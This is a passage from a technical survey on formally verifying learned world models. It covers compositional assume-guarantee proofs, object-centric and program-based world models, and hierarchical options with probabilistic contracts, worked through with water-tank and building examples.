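Other researchers extract compact, readable models from much richer scenes, but don't prove them sound. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) learns the rules of video games from recordings. A neural network first finds the recurring figures, or sprites, and places them on a grid. A search then builds a short program of if-then rules for each sprite, adding or removing a rule whenever this brings the predicted frames closer to the recorded ones. One learned rule makes a ghost follow Pac-Man whenever Pac-Man is on the map.

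The experiments used a simplified Pac-Man, with one ghost on an 8 by 8 map, and the Atari game River Raid. The Pac-Man grid allows 15⁶⁴ (about 10⁷⁵) arrangements of sprites, although the game can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Two of the four Pac-Man programs were correct. In the extracted model, a ghost that Pac-Man eats disappears, while in the game it turns into a pair of eyes. A model checker would therefore confirm that eaten ghosts never turn into eyes, which is true of the program but false of the game. The River Raid programs were worse, partly because some boats rarely appeared in the recording.

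Such mistakes barely show in the scores Goel and colleagues used, which were image similarity and prediction error. On the Pac-Man test video, an older method that had only learned to repeat the previous frame had a prediction error of 6.91, slightly better than the extracted programs' 7.06.

*Tycho* (2026) presents a system that writes programs to model the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI agents. The system checks each program by replaying recorded moves, and separately tests whether the program recognises winning and fatal moves. According to the paper, a plan found using the program is consistent with the program, but unobserved moves may turn out differently in the game. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows that linear readouts can recover object positions from neural models of Breakout and Pong. Those positions could serve as the variables of an abstraction,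 but the readouts don't bound how the positions change.

A few preprint searches found no verified finite abstraction of an Atari-scale or 3D game environment. The braking images come from a 3D driving simulator, but the abstraction covers only one car's distance and speed in a single scenario. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) verifies agents in full Atari games by running the game emulator and labelling every state the agent reaches. It uses the emulator because complete models of the games are unavailable and abstractions are hard to construct automatically.

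Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) give the closest result with a learned finite model in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They divide a grid world with moving obstacles into rooms and learn a small MDP for each, with a statistical bound on its error. As with the auto-encoded MDPs, the bound covers only the average error, so it doesn't prove that the small models are sound.

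## Whether a learned model can be verified part by part

Dividing each of 24 variables into ten intervals produces a grid of 10²⁴ cells, but checking the variables one at a time would involve only 240 intervals. Compositional verification aims for a similar reduction by proving properties of each part of a system and combining the proofs. Since the parts affect one another, a proof about one part usually has to assume something about the others.

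### One tank above another

Suppose the water tank drains into an identical tank below it. The upper tank's level x still becomes 0.5x + 1.2 each minute. The water it loses, 0.5x, falls into the lower tank, whose level y becomes 0.5y + 0.5x. Both levels start below 1 metre, and the lower one must never reach 3 metres.

With four one-metre cells per tank, a joint model has 16 cells. To check the lower tank alone, assume that the upper level stays below 3 metres. The lower tank then receives less than 1.5 metres of water a minute:

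| Cell | Lower level now | Lower level a minute later | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 m | 0 to 2 m | A, B |
| B | 1 to 2 m | 0.5 to 2.5 m | A, B, C |
| C | 2 to 3 m | 1 m to just under 3 m | B, C |
| D | 3 to 4 m | 1.5 to 3.5 m | B, C, D |

No path from A leads to D, so the lower tank is safe if the assumption holds. The original four-cell abstraction of the upper tank proves the assumption, so the proof for both tanks uses eight cells. In a chain of 26 such tanks, every tank below the first relies on the same assumption about the one above it, so the same eight cells are enough to prove the whole chain safe. A joint model of the chain would have 4²⁶ cells.

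Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the rule behind this argument:

If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. "True" stands for no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ denotes the two parts running together. Here M₁ is the lower tank, M₂ is the upper tank, A is the 3-metre limit on the upper tank's level, and P is the same limit on the lower tank's level.

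The rule saves work only if A is simple. To establish ⟨A, M₁, P⟩, a model checker runs M₁ together with A, so an assumption with as many states as M₂ makes this check as large as the original problem. In the example, A is a fixed limit and needs only one state.

### When each part relies on the other

Now suppose the two tanks exchange water, so that each minute a tank's new level is half its old level plus 0.4 times the other tank's old level plus 0.3 metres. If both levels are below 3 metres, both are still below 3 metres a minute later, since 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3. The proof for each tank can assume that the other is safe without being circular, because each new level depends only on the levels a minute earlier. Both tanks start out safe, so they are safe after one minute, therefore after two, and so on.

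Without the delay, the argument can fail. If two alarms are wired together so that each rings exactly when the other does, each is silent if the other is silent, but both could be ringing. Even with the delay, the argument can fail for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two controllers each wait for the other to open its valve first, each will eventually open its valve if the other does, but neither valve ever opens.

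*Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* compares several combinations of component and contract types and finds that only one avoids circular dependence. In that combination, the components are Moore machines, whose outputs depend on stored state and not on inputs from the same step, and each guarantee depends only on earlier steps. A world model that computes the entire next state from the current one has the necessary delay.

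### Finding the assumption

Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried the method on large designs in *You assume, we guarantee* and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified stand-ins for the other components. For years, engineers had to write these by hand.

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) automated this step with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions:

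1. The learner proposes an assumption A.
2. A model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under A. If it doesn't, A permits too much, and the learner removes the offending behaviour.
3. The checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, the proof is complete.
4. If M₂ violates A, the checker replays the violating run with M₁. Either the run breaks P, which is a real bug, or A was too strict and the learner adds the run to it.

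*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) reports that checking a system part by part can scale much better than checking it as a whole.

Another option is to compute the weakest assumption, which permits every behaviour of the environment that keeps M₁ safe. For the lower tank, it permits any inflow below 3 − 0.5y metres. An empty tank could take almost 3 metres at once, but a nearly full one only 1.5. Because this limit depends on y, the assumption has to track y, so it needs more states than an assumption with a fixed limit of 1.5. The standard algorithm also has to convert the assumption into a deterministic automaton, which in the worst case turns s states into 2ˢ.

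### Leaving out the perception network

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed giving each neural network a contract, so that engineers could verify the rest of the system without analysing the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centre line and its heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

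Researchers built a finite model of an aircraft and its controller, in which a neural network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states and produced an automaton that accepts only safe sequences of estimates.

| Possible network outputs | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
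| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption grows only in proportion to the number of outputs, and it allows many wrong estimates. In the coarsest version, six of the nine possible estimates are safe when the aircraft is well to one side but pointing straight ahead. Three are safe when it is also pointing sharply outwards.

However, this proves only ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption A, because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose a monitor that checks the network's estimates against A during operation. With error rates measured on 11,108 images, the probability that the network violates A approaches 1 as the run gets longer, even for the more accurate of two networks. The aircraft therefore needs a safe fallback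 for when the monitor detects a violation.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a table of how often it produces each estimate for each true state, measured on labelled images. The table's size doesn't depend on the size of the network. The paper uses separate tables for bright and dark images because TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly 91% of the time in bright light and 54% in the dark. Over 40 steps from a good starting position, the aircraft has up to a 3% chance of straying too far from the centre line in bright light and up to a 55% chance in the dark. A single table made from all the images gives 31%, which is wrong for both conditions.

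They also used a grid of at most 61,200 states to model a simulated racing car with 21 LiDAR (laser distance) readings. The calculations that their later analyses reuse took 80 seconds for the aircraft and six minutes for the car.

These tables treat the errors at successive steps as independent once the true state is known. Suppose an accident requires five wrong estimates in a row, and each has a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, this sequence occurs once in 100,000 attempts. But if sun glare causes the first error and lasts through the next four estimates, the sequence could occur almost once in ten attempts.

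### Dividing the proof about a neural controller

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided a driving task over time rather than dividing the system into components. Their simulated racing car has four state variables and steers by LiDAR. An earlier paper on the car, *Case Study* (2019), assumed a square track with only right turns. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car can safely complete any sequence of five kinds of track segment, provided it enters each segment within a narrow range of positions and headings, at a single speed. For each of the four kinds of turn, they had to split the starting region into 1,000 pieces. Verifying a piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average, and verifying all of them took about 36,500 hours.

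Ivanov and colleagues also point out that contracts for neural controllers are hard to write, because turning a safety requirement for the whole control loop into one on the network's inputs and outputs is essentially as hard as finding an invariant of the loop.

Once someone has proposed an invariant, splitting its proof into parts can make verification much easier. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou, 2023) breaks the one-step check of the invariant into smaller checks by inserting intermediate conditions. In the case studies, verification that had taken hours or never finished then took seconds. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) reports what may be the first proof about a system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover,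 a program that checks proofs written with human guidance. The proof was feasible only because the tool Vehicle kept the network behind a separate interface.

A single network can also be cut between its layers. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) first compute a wide range for each value at the cut. They then sample the values that occur, propose narrower ranges, and use a verifier to correct any that are too narrow. The corrected ranges become the assumption for the next piece of the network. On seven networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing tools. Two of those tools ran out of graphics memory on networks with more than nine blocks of three convolutional layers.

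This could make it possible to bound one step of a much larger world model. It wouldn't reduce the number of states, because the cut divides the calculation within a step into stages and doesn't separate the variables that carry over to the next step.

### Networks of continuous subsystems

Control theorists have conditions for when separate proofs about continuous subsystems can be combined, based on how strongly each subsystem reacts to the others. In the two tanks that exchange water, permanently raising one level by 1 centimetre eventually raises the other by 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 centimetres, a gain of 0.8. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round. If each tank instead received 0.6 times the other's level, with the extra water coming from outside, the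 product would be 1.44 and the levels could grow without limit.

The same calculation gives a limit on the error when each part is abstracted separately. Suppose rounding adds up to 1 centimetre of error to each level every minute. In an isolated tank, the error settles at 2 centimetres or less, because half of it disappears each minute. In the coupled pair, it can reach 10 centimetres. In general, if an isolated part has an error of at most e and the gains from all its neighbours add up to g, its error in the network is at most e/(1 − g). This holds if g is below 1 and every part has the same e and g.

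Published test cases for these methods include rings of 1,000 rooms with one temperature variable each. If each room keeps 75% of its temperature every minute and takes on 10% of each neighbour's and 5% of the outdoor temperature, the total gain is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The coupling then multiplies errors by at most five, whether the ring has ten rooms or 1,000. With ten cells per room, the method needs 10,000 cells in total, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a joint grid. It works this well because the rooms are identical one-variable problems, each weakly coupled to only two neighbours.

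Dissipativity conditions can allow stronger coupling when effects cancel. Each part has a storage function V, which resembles stored energy, and a supply rate, which limits how much V can rise in one step given the incoming signal w and the outgoing signal y. If the supply rates of all the parts always add up to zero or less, the sum of their storage functions never rises and can serve as a barrier certificate. For example, suppose two parts each have the supply rate wy, the first receives −y₂ and the second receives y₁. The supply rates add up to −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0, however large the signals are. The small-gain condition ignores signs, so it rejects this pair if the product of the gains is 1 or more.

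### How often decomposition has saved work

In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke compared automated assume-guarantee reasoning with checking the whole system at once. They tried every way of dividing their example systems into two parts, used two different verifiers, and made the systems larger by adding repeated tasks. Decomposition could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only by a few sizes, which they call discouraging.

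This evidence is more credible because Cobleigh had helped develop the automated method, but the study covered only two-way divisions of conventional finite-state systems. In the taxiing example, composition helped in a different way, by removing a component that no model checker could have handled.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also object that compositional methods don't reduce the computation needed to abstract each subsystem. Samari and colleagues note that this computation typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs as well as the number of state variables, so the signals a subsystem receives add to it. The table shows the effect for a system with 24 variables and ten cells for each variable or input.

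| Number of parts | Variables in each part | Inputs from other parts | Total cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 120,000 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 billion |
| 12 | 2 | 22 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

If every part depends on every variable, as in the last row, dividing the system makes the problem larger. An engineer can allow for the inputs' whole range at once instead of dividing it into cells, as in the proof for the lower tank, but the results are loose when the coupling is strong.

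### A world model without given parts

A circuit's designer defines its modules and the wires between them before verification begins. A world model trained end to end has one long latent vector with no marked boundaries between parts, so verifying it part by part requires imposing parts during training or discovering them afterwards.

The numbers that pass between parts also need a stable meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. For example, a contract might require a perception module to report the distance to an obstacle with an error of at most half a metre. That contract doesn't apply to a latent entry that mixes distance with lighting, and retraining can change the mixture.

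The amount of coupling between a network's stored values depends on how it stores its information. Suppose two separate tanks keep 50% and 90% of their water each minute. If a network stores the sum s and difference d of their levels, then each minute s becomes 0.7s − 0.2d and d becomes 0.7d − 0.2s. The two stored values appear to interact, although the tanks don't. A search for independent parts therefore has to consider combinations of stored values as well as the individual values.

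The grid for HorizontalCAS, one of the largest built around a neural network, has 74 million cells, enough to cover seven variables with ten cells each. At that scale, the coupling should be weak enough that a part's own variables and its inputs together number no more than seven. The total gain g also matters, because the cell width must be multiplied by 1 − g to keep the final error the same. A gain of 0.5 halves the cell width, which multiplies the number of cells by 16 for four variables and by 128 for seven. A gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10,000 for four variables and by 10 million for seven.

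Suppose an engineer could divide a 512-entry memory into 256 parts, each with two entries of its own, two inputs and a total gain of 0.5. Each part would need about 160,000 cells, for a total of about 41 million, which existing tools could handle. In a fully connected network, each part would have 510 inputs instead of two.

Some systems also lack a finite gain. A robot's position is the running sum of its velocity, so a constant velocity error of 1 millimetre per step makes the position error grow without limit. Separate proofs of the parts could then cover only a limited number of steps, unless feedback corrects the position.

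The safety property must also be divisible. "The two arms never collide" concerns both arms at once. Requiring each arm to stay on its own side of a line allows separate proofs, but it forbids many safe movements, including handing an object across the line.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes building compositional structure into the world model, so that an agent can combine parts that a verifier has already checked. This is a research agenda, and its success depends on whether training can produce such parts without making the model's predictions much worse.

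## Whether networks can learn a world model in separate objects and factors

The objects in a scene are natural candidates for the separate parts that compositional proofs require. An object-centric world model stores one latent vector, called a slot, per object and applies the same interaction rule to every object. In a factored MDP, which is more general, the state is a list of variables, and each variable has its own transition rule that depends on only a few of the others. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats object-centric models as the special case in which the variables form one group per object.

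Ten objects, each with 100 possible states, have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. The table shows how many transition probabilities a model needs for one action.

| What the model stores | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One joint table | 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| One table per object, which reads all ten objects | 10 × 10²⁰ × 100 | 10²³ |
| One factor per ordered pair of objects | 90 × 100² × 100 | 90 million |
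| One pairwise factor that all pairs share | 100² × 100 | 1 million |

A pairwise factor gives the probability of an object's next state given its current state and that of one other object. The model also needs a rule for combining the nine influences on each object, such as adding forces or multiplying probabilities. Most of the saving comes from limiting the inputs to each rule.

### How slots learn to represent objects

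Most current models build on slot attention, which *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) describes:

1. A vision network turns the image into feature vectors, one for each small patch.
2. The model draws a fixed number of slots at random from a learned distribution.
3. Each patch divides its attention among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for patches. Each slot updates itself from the patches it wins, and the competition runs for several rounds.
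4. A decoder reconstructs the patch features from the slots, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

This procedure doesn't define what an object is, and *Slot-JEPA* (2026) warns that slots need not correspond to physical objects. A second network, often a transformer, then learns to predict the next slots from the current ones. In a transformer, the prediction for each slot can depend on every other slot at every step. Such a model applies the same rule to all its objects but lacks the short lists of dependencies that make a factored MDP small.

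A slot also has far more than 100 states. *MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses slots of 128 numbers, so dividing each number's range into just two intervals gives 3 × 10³⁸ cells for one object. The model therefore runs its dynamics on a simpler state. It computes a position-like quantity from the pixels assigned to each slot, and a velocity from how much that quantity has changed since the previous frame. *SCOUT* (2026) simplifies further, predicting only whether each object moves and by how much in three coordinates. Ten intervals per coordinate would give 1,000 cells per object, but the model assumes rigid objects that never appear or vanish, and it leaves out their orientation.

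### The record in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues tested their model on synthetic videos with a handful of objects. On OBJ3D, it has six slots, including one for the background, and predicts 30 frames from six input frames. On CLEVRER, where objects collide and hide one another, it has seven slots and predicts ten frames. On Physion, which simulates events such as falling dominoes, it has six slots and predicts 35 frames, sampling every third frame.

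Older slot models match the first predicted frame, but over 30 frames their objects change colour, shape and relative position. On OBJ3D, Wang and colleagues reduced the squared image error by a third compared with the best of these models. The error in the objects' final positions matters more for a safety proof, and they reduced it by only 9.5%.

Slots can help with planning. *Slot-MPC* (2026) chooses robot actions that bring the predicted slots close to those of a goal image, and reports more efficient planning than with a single vector for the whole scene. But a good planning score doesn't show that the slots match the objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared two slot encoders on the block-pushing task PushT. Planning succeeded in 85% of trials with the encoder that gave each object its own slot, and in 75% with the one that split objects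 across several slots and mixed them with the background. Adding the agent's own position readings and an extra training task raised the second encoder's success rate to 85% too, although its slots were still badly separated. Every model failed when the researchers changed the objects' shapes.

*When Slots Compete* (2026) addresses this splitting by merging slots that overlap. A slot can also switch from one object to another. In a driving video in *iSEE* (2026), a cyclist hides a car, and an older model's slot moves from the car to the cyclist. The newer model's slot returns to the car when the car reappears. A proof that a vehicle keeps its distance from "slot 3" would no longer apply to the car if slot 3 stopped representing it.

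Object-centric models can also fail when objects interact. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained an object-centric model of a robot arm that lifts objects. Over 15 steps, it predicted images about as well as DreamerV3. But policies trained on it learned to reach the object and then struggled to grasp and lift it, performing worse than policies trained on DreamerV3. The model's values for the object's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, just because the arm was near. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these changes cause the poor control. A verifier would also have to handle a dependence between arm and object that doesn't exist in the physical system.

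### World models as many small programs

A program can make its dependencies explicit. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write hundreds of short Python programs, each for one regularity, such as a player dying on touching a skull. Their predictions combine as a weighted product:

p(next observation) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation)^θᵢ

Training fits the weights θᵢ and deletes programs with low weights. If two programs of weight 1 give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 that the player moves left, the products are 0.48 for moving left and 0.08 for not moving left, which normalize to a combined probability of 86% for moving left. A program that makes no prediction gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't change the result.

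The method treats all attributes of all objects as independent given the history, which keeps the calculation small but can produce impossible scenes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore add learned constraints that exclude such scenes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, this raised the number of successful plans from two of nine to five of nine.

The model of that game has more than 4,000 lines of code, learned initially from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. An agent that planned with it collected the first key, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to do in 20 million steps. On random test frames, the model predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly but only 31% of complete observations. Small errors in each factor compound, so four independent attributes, each predicted correctly 76% of the time, would all be right only 33% of the time. The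 objects came from a detector that the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game.

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) moved to a survival game whose state has more than 100 entries. Each of their programs has a condition for when it applies and predicts only the few entries it governs. Given 7 to 11 candidates for the next state, the model ranked the true one first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of fitting weights and 8.5% for guessing. It still identified the better of two plans in all three test scenarios, with some plans longer than 30 steps. *CASSANDRA* (2026) criticises both methods for handling only categorical outcomes.

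The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 test whether rules can be divided by object. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) completed 20 of the 25 public games using a language model that writes and repairs a program for each game. In one game, the paper compared several ways of organising the code. Predictions of unseen transitions were worst when programs had to assign every rule to an object type or a relation between types, because effects involving several objects at once are hard to assign to any one of them. The best programs kept a separate record for each object but computed interactions jointly.

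Success in these games doesn't require a factored program. *Tycho* imposes no fixed division into objects. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with an executable model that it checked against recorded moves. At the highest effort setting, it also completed them all with only a written description of the game. Checking against recorded moves again leaves unrecorded moves untested.

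### When a network can recover the true objects

Many different latent vectors can explain the same images equally well, so a network that reconstructs images perfectly may still mix up the objects. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved the first theorem on when this cannot happen. It makes two assumptions about how scenes produce images:

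- Each pixel depends on at most one object.
- No object's pixels divide into two groups that share no information.

Each slot in a learned model encodes exactly one object if the model is invertible, draws each pixel from at most one slot, and has the same number of latent variables as the scene. This holds even when the objects are correlated, as cups and tables are.

The proof relies on counting latent numbers. For example, two discs might each be described by three numbers, for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. Half a disc is enough to determine all three, so a slot would need six numbers to draw half of each disc, but it has only three.

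The argument fails if slots have more capacity than they need to describe one object. Brady and colleagues trained existing models with 16 numbers per slot on shapes with only five properties. The slots tended to carry information about several objects, although the decoder presumably ignored the extra information when drawing the image. A dynamics network that reads those slots could still use it.

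Real scenes also violate the assumption about pixels. A pixel depends on two objects when it shows a reflection, a translucent surface, or the border where one object hides another. Swapping two slots usually leaves the image unchanged, so the map from slots to images isn't invertible either. The theorem gives no error bound for models that satisfy its conditions only approximately.

A later theorem relaxes the pixel condition. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to affect the same pixel as long as interactions between objects are simpler than those within an object. They measure complexity by derivatives. If a pixel's brightness is a + b, where a and b belong to different objects, changing a doesn't alter the effect of changing b. If the brightness is ab, the effect of changing b is proportional to a. The proof covers both kinds of interaction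 but none more complex. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which slots remain correct for new combinations of familiar objects. The experiments in both papers used synthetic images of simple objects.

These theorems concern how a scene produces an image. They don't imply that each object's motion depends on only a few others.

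### Why factored rules don't give factored answers

Even a perfectly factored model can require analysing its factors jointly. For example, three tanks stand in a row, with 2 litres of water in the first and none in the others. Each tank holds at most 2 litres, and each minute an operator may move one litre between neighbouring tanks. A tank's next level depends only on the action, its own level and its neighbours' levels. The requirement is that the three tanks never all contain water at once.

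The requirement holds, because two whole litres can't occupy three tanks. But a checker can prove it only if it keeps track of all three levels together:

| What the checker records | Combinations it allows | Includes 1 litre in every tank? |
|---|---|---|
| All three levels together | 6 | No |
| Possible levels for each pair of tanks | 11 | Yes |
| Possible levels for each tank | 27 | Yes |

Any two of the tanks can hold 1 litre each at the same time, so records of pairs of tanks cannot rule out the unsafe combination. The first and third tanks never exchange water directly, but after two minutes their levels become related through the second tank.

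The joint answer can be small. The condition "the total is 2 litres" describes all six states and is an invariant, but the checker has to find it, and it involves every tank.

Value functions, which give the probability of failure from each state, likewise come to depend on more objects with each step they look ahead. Suppose ten objects with 100 states each form a chain, the actions follow a fixed schedule, and failure depends only on the last object. The probability of failure one step ahead depends on the last two objects, so its table has 10⁴ entries. Two steps ahead, it depends on three objects and the table has 10⁶ entries. Nine steps ahead, it depends on all ten and the table has 10²⁰. In a transformer that lets every slot read every other, it can depend on every object after one step. Distant objects may have weak enough influence to bound instead of tabulating, as in the ring of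 1,000 rooms, but the effects of collisions between objects are rarely weak.

### Whether anyone has verified such a model

One preprint search found no formally verified object-centric or factored world model of any size, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest result was *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025), which computes exact bounds for Markov processes whose transition probabilities and rewards come from machine-learning models. Its case study is in healthcare, and the states in its models don't represent objects.

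Program-based models look like the easiest candidates, because decision diagrams work best when each rule depends on few variables. The game that Khan and colleagues modelled would still have about 10³⁰ states, even if each of 100 entries had only two values. Accuracy is a more immediate obstacle, since a proof about a program that predicts 31% of observations correctly would establish little about the game.

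## Whether longer time steps and hierarchies shrink the problem

A long task can also be divided over time. A robot delivering a parcel across a building makes thousands of small movements, but someone giving it directions would mention only the doors. In reinforcement learning, an option is a sub-policy for one part of a task, such as getting from one door to the next. It has a set of entry states where it may start, a set of exit states where it stops, and a rule for choosing actions in between.

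Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, add a time limit and a contract to each option. From every entry state, the option must reach an exit state within the limit with at least a stated probability p. Their high-level model treats each option as a single action that leads to the option's exit with probability p and to a failure state otherwise. It merges entry states into one high-level state if the same options can start from them.

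### A building with 20 rooms

Suppose a building has 20 rooms, and each room has 10,000 low-level states (four variables with ten cells each) and takes 100 steps to cross. A flat model of the building has 200,000 states, and a route through every room takes 2,000 steps. The alternative is to check each room separately and then search a graph of 20 states, one per room, where the same route takes 20 steps.

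| | Flat model | Room by room |
|---|---|---|
| States in memory at once | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Low-level states checked in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Memory per action for a dense transition table | 320 GB | 0.8 GB |
| State updates in value iteration | 400 million | 20 million |

The last row assumes that each sweep of value iteration carries information back one step, so the flat model needs about 2,000 sweeps and each room about 100. If all the rooms are identical, one check covers them all and the number of updates falls by another factor of 20. But a room with four exits needs a separate check for each exit. If the best way out depends on the way in, the graph also needs a state for each door instead of each room.

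These savings are not exponential. The robot is in only one room at a time, so the rooms' states add up instead of multiplying, even in the flat model. Within a room, the hierarchy removes no variables, so adding two variables with ten cells each would still raise the room's 10,000 states to a million. The high-level graph can also grow exponentially. If each of the 20 rooms has a cupboard that can be open or shut, and the task depends on all the cupboards, the graph needs 20 × 2²⁰ states, or about 21 million.

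### How errors combine

A plan of k options succeeds with probability at least pᵏ, even if the steps are not independent. Its probability of success is the product of each option's probability of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. Each factor is at least p because the contract covers every entry state, including the one where the previous option stopped. Neary and colleagues prove the general version, in which the real system's probability of success is at least the one computed in the high-level model.

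Over 50 steps, options that are each 99% reliable guarantee only a 60.5% chance of overall success, and options that are each 99.9% reliable guarantee 95.1%. Guaranteeing 99% requires each option's reliability, p, to be at least 0.99^(1/50), or about 99.98%, which allows one failure in roughly 5,000 attempts.

If all 50 steps use the same option, confirming that reliability with 95% confidence takes about 14,900 failure-free runs of the option. Testing the whole plan instead takes 299 failure-free runs of 50 steps each, which is almost the same amount of work. The hierarchy therefore reduces testing only when other plans reuse the option.

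Contracts that hold with certainty don't weaken over a long plan, because k of them in sequence hold with probability 1ᵏ = 1. Ivanov and colleagues used such contracts in their racing-car proof, but checking them on the full low-level dynamics took 36,500 hours of computing.

### Large models with a hand-written hierarchy

The largest hierarchical results are for handwritten models. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) exploits parts of a model that are similar but not identical. In the paper's introductory example, a protocol sends a token three times over a channel whose quality varies. Each transmission is the same small model with a different success probability.

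The method first computes bounds that hold for the whole range of success probabilities, from 0.32 to 0.78. Each transmission then takes between 2.56 and 6.25 time units on average, so the total is between 7.68 and 18.75. Splitting the range in two narrows the bounds on the total to 10.12 and 14.25, and the exact answer is about 12.3. The bounds are sound at every stage, so an engineer can stop refining them as soon as they are tight enough.

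One of the largest benchmarks has about a billion states, divided into 236,802 parts of 2,801 states each. With 8 GB of memory, solving every part separately took 738 seconds, while computing a lower bound that was at least 90% of the upper bound took 43 seconds. The method assumes that the best policy within a part is also best for the whole system, and the prototype allows each part at most two exits.

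That assumption often fails when a room has several exits. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, give an example with two exits. One policy reaches them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If the chance of later reaching the goal is 90% from the first exit and 10% from the second, the second policy is better, at 28% against 22%. If those chances are swapped, the first policy is better, at 38% against 12%, so the choice between them depends on what lies beyond the room.

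The solution is to keep the whole trade-off curve for each room, with guaranteed upper and lower bounds, and combine the curves. This scales to models with billions of states.

An earlier tool, from *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023), computes exact answers by recording, for each part of a model, the result of every policy that no other policy clearly beats. It solved models with 10⁸ to 10⁹ states in 6 to 130 seconds on a laptop. Much of the speed came from solving identical parts only once. When the researchers made the tool treat copies of a part as different, the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of versions.

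Where to divide the model also matters, and the best level isn't known in advance. On a packet-transmission model with 250,000 states, the tool took 1 to 3 seconds when each batch of packets was one part, while PRISM took about a minute on the undivided model. When the model was divided down to single states, the tool timed out after 20 minutes.

### Policies learned room by room

Neary and colleagues applied their contracts to trained neural policies. In a labyrinth with 1,600 states and 12 options, an agent had to reach the goal with at least 95% probability. Each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by another. An optimiser chose the least demanding contracts that would still meet the target, and the agent trained only the options that the current plan needed.

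The first plan took the shortest route, past pools of lava, and required 97% reliability in one lava room. The option for that room had reached 88% when its training budget ran out. The planner then switched to a longer route with five options at 99% each, for a combined reliability of 95.1%.

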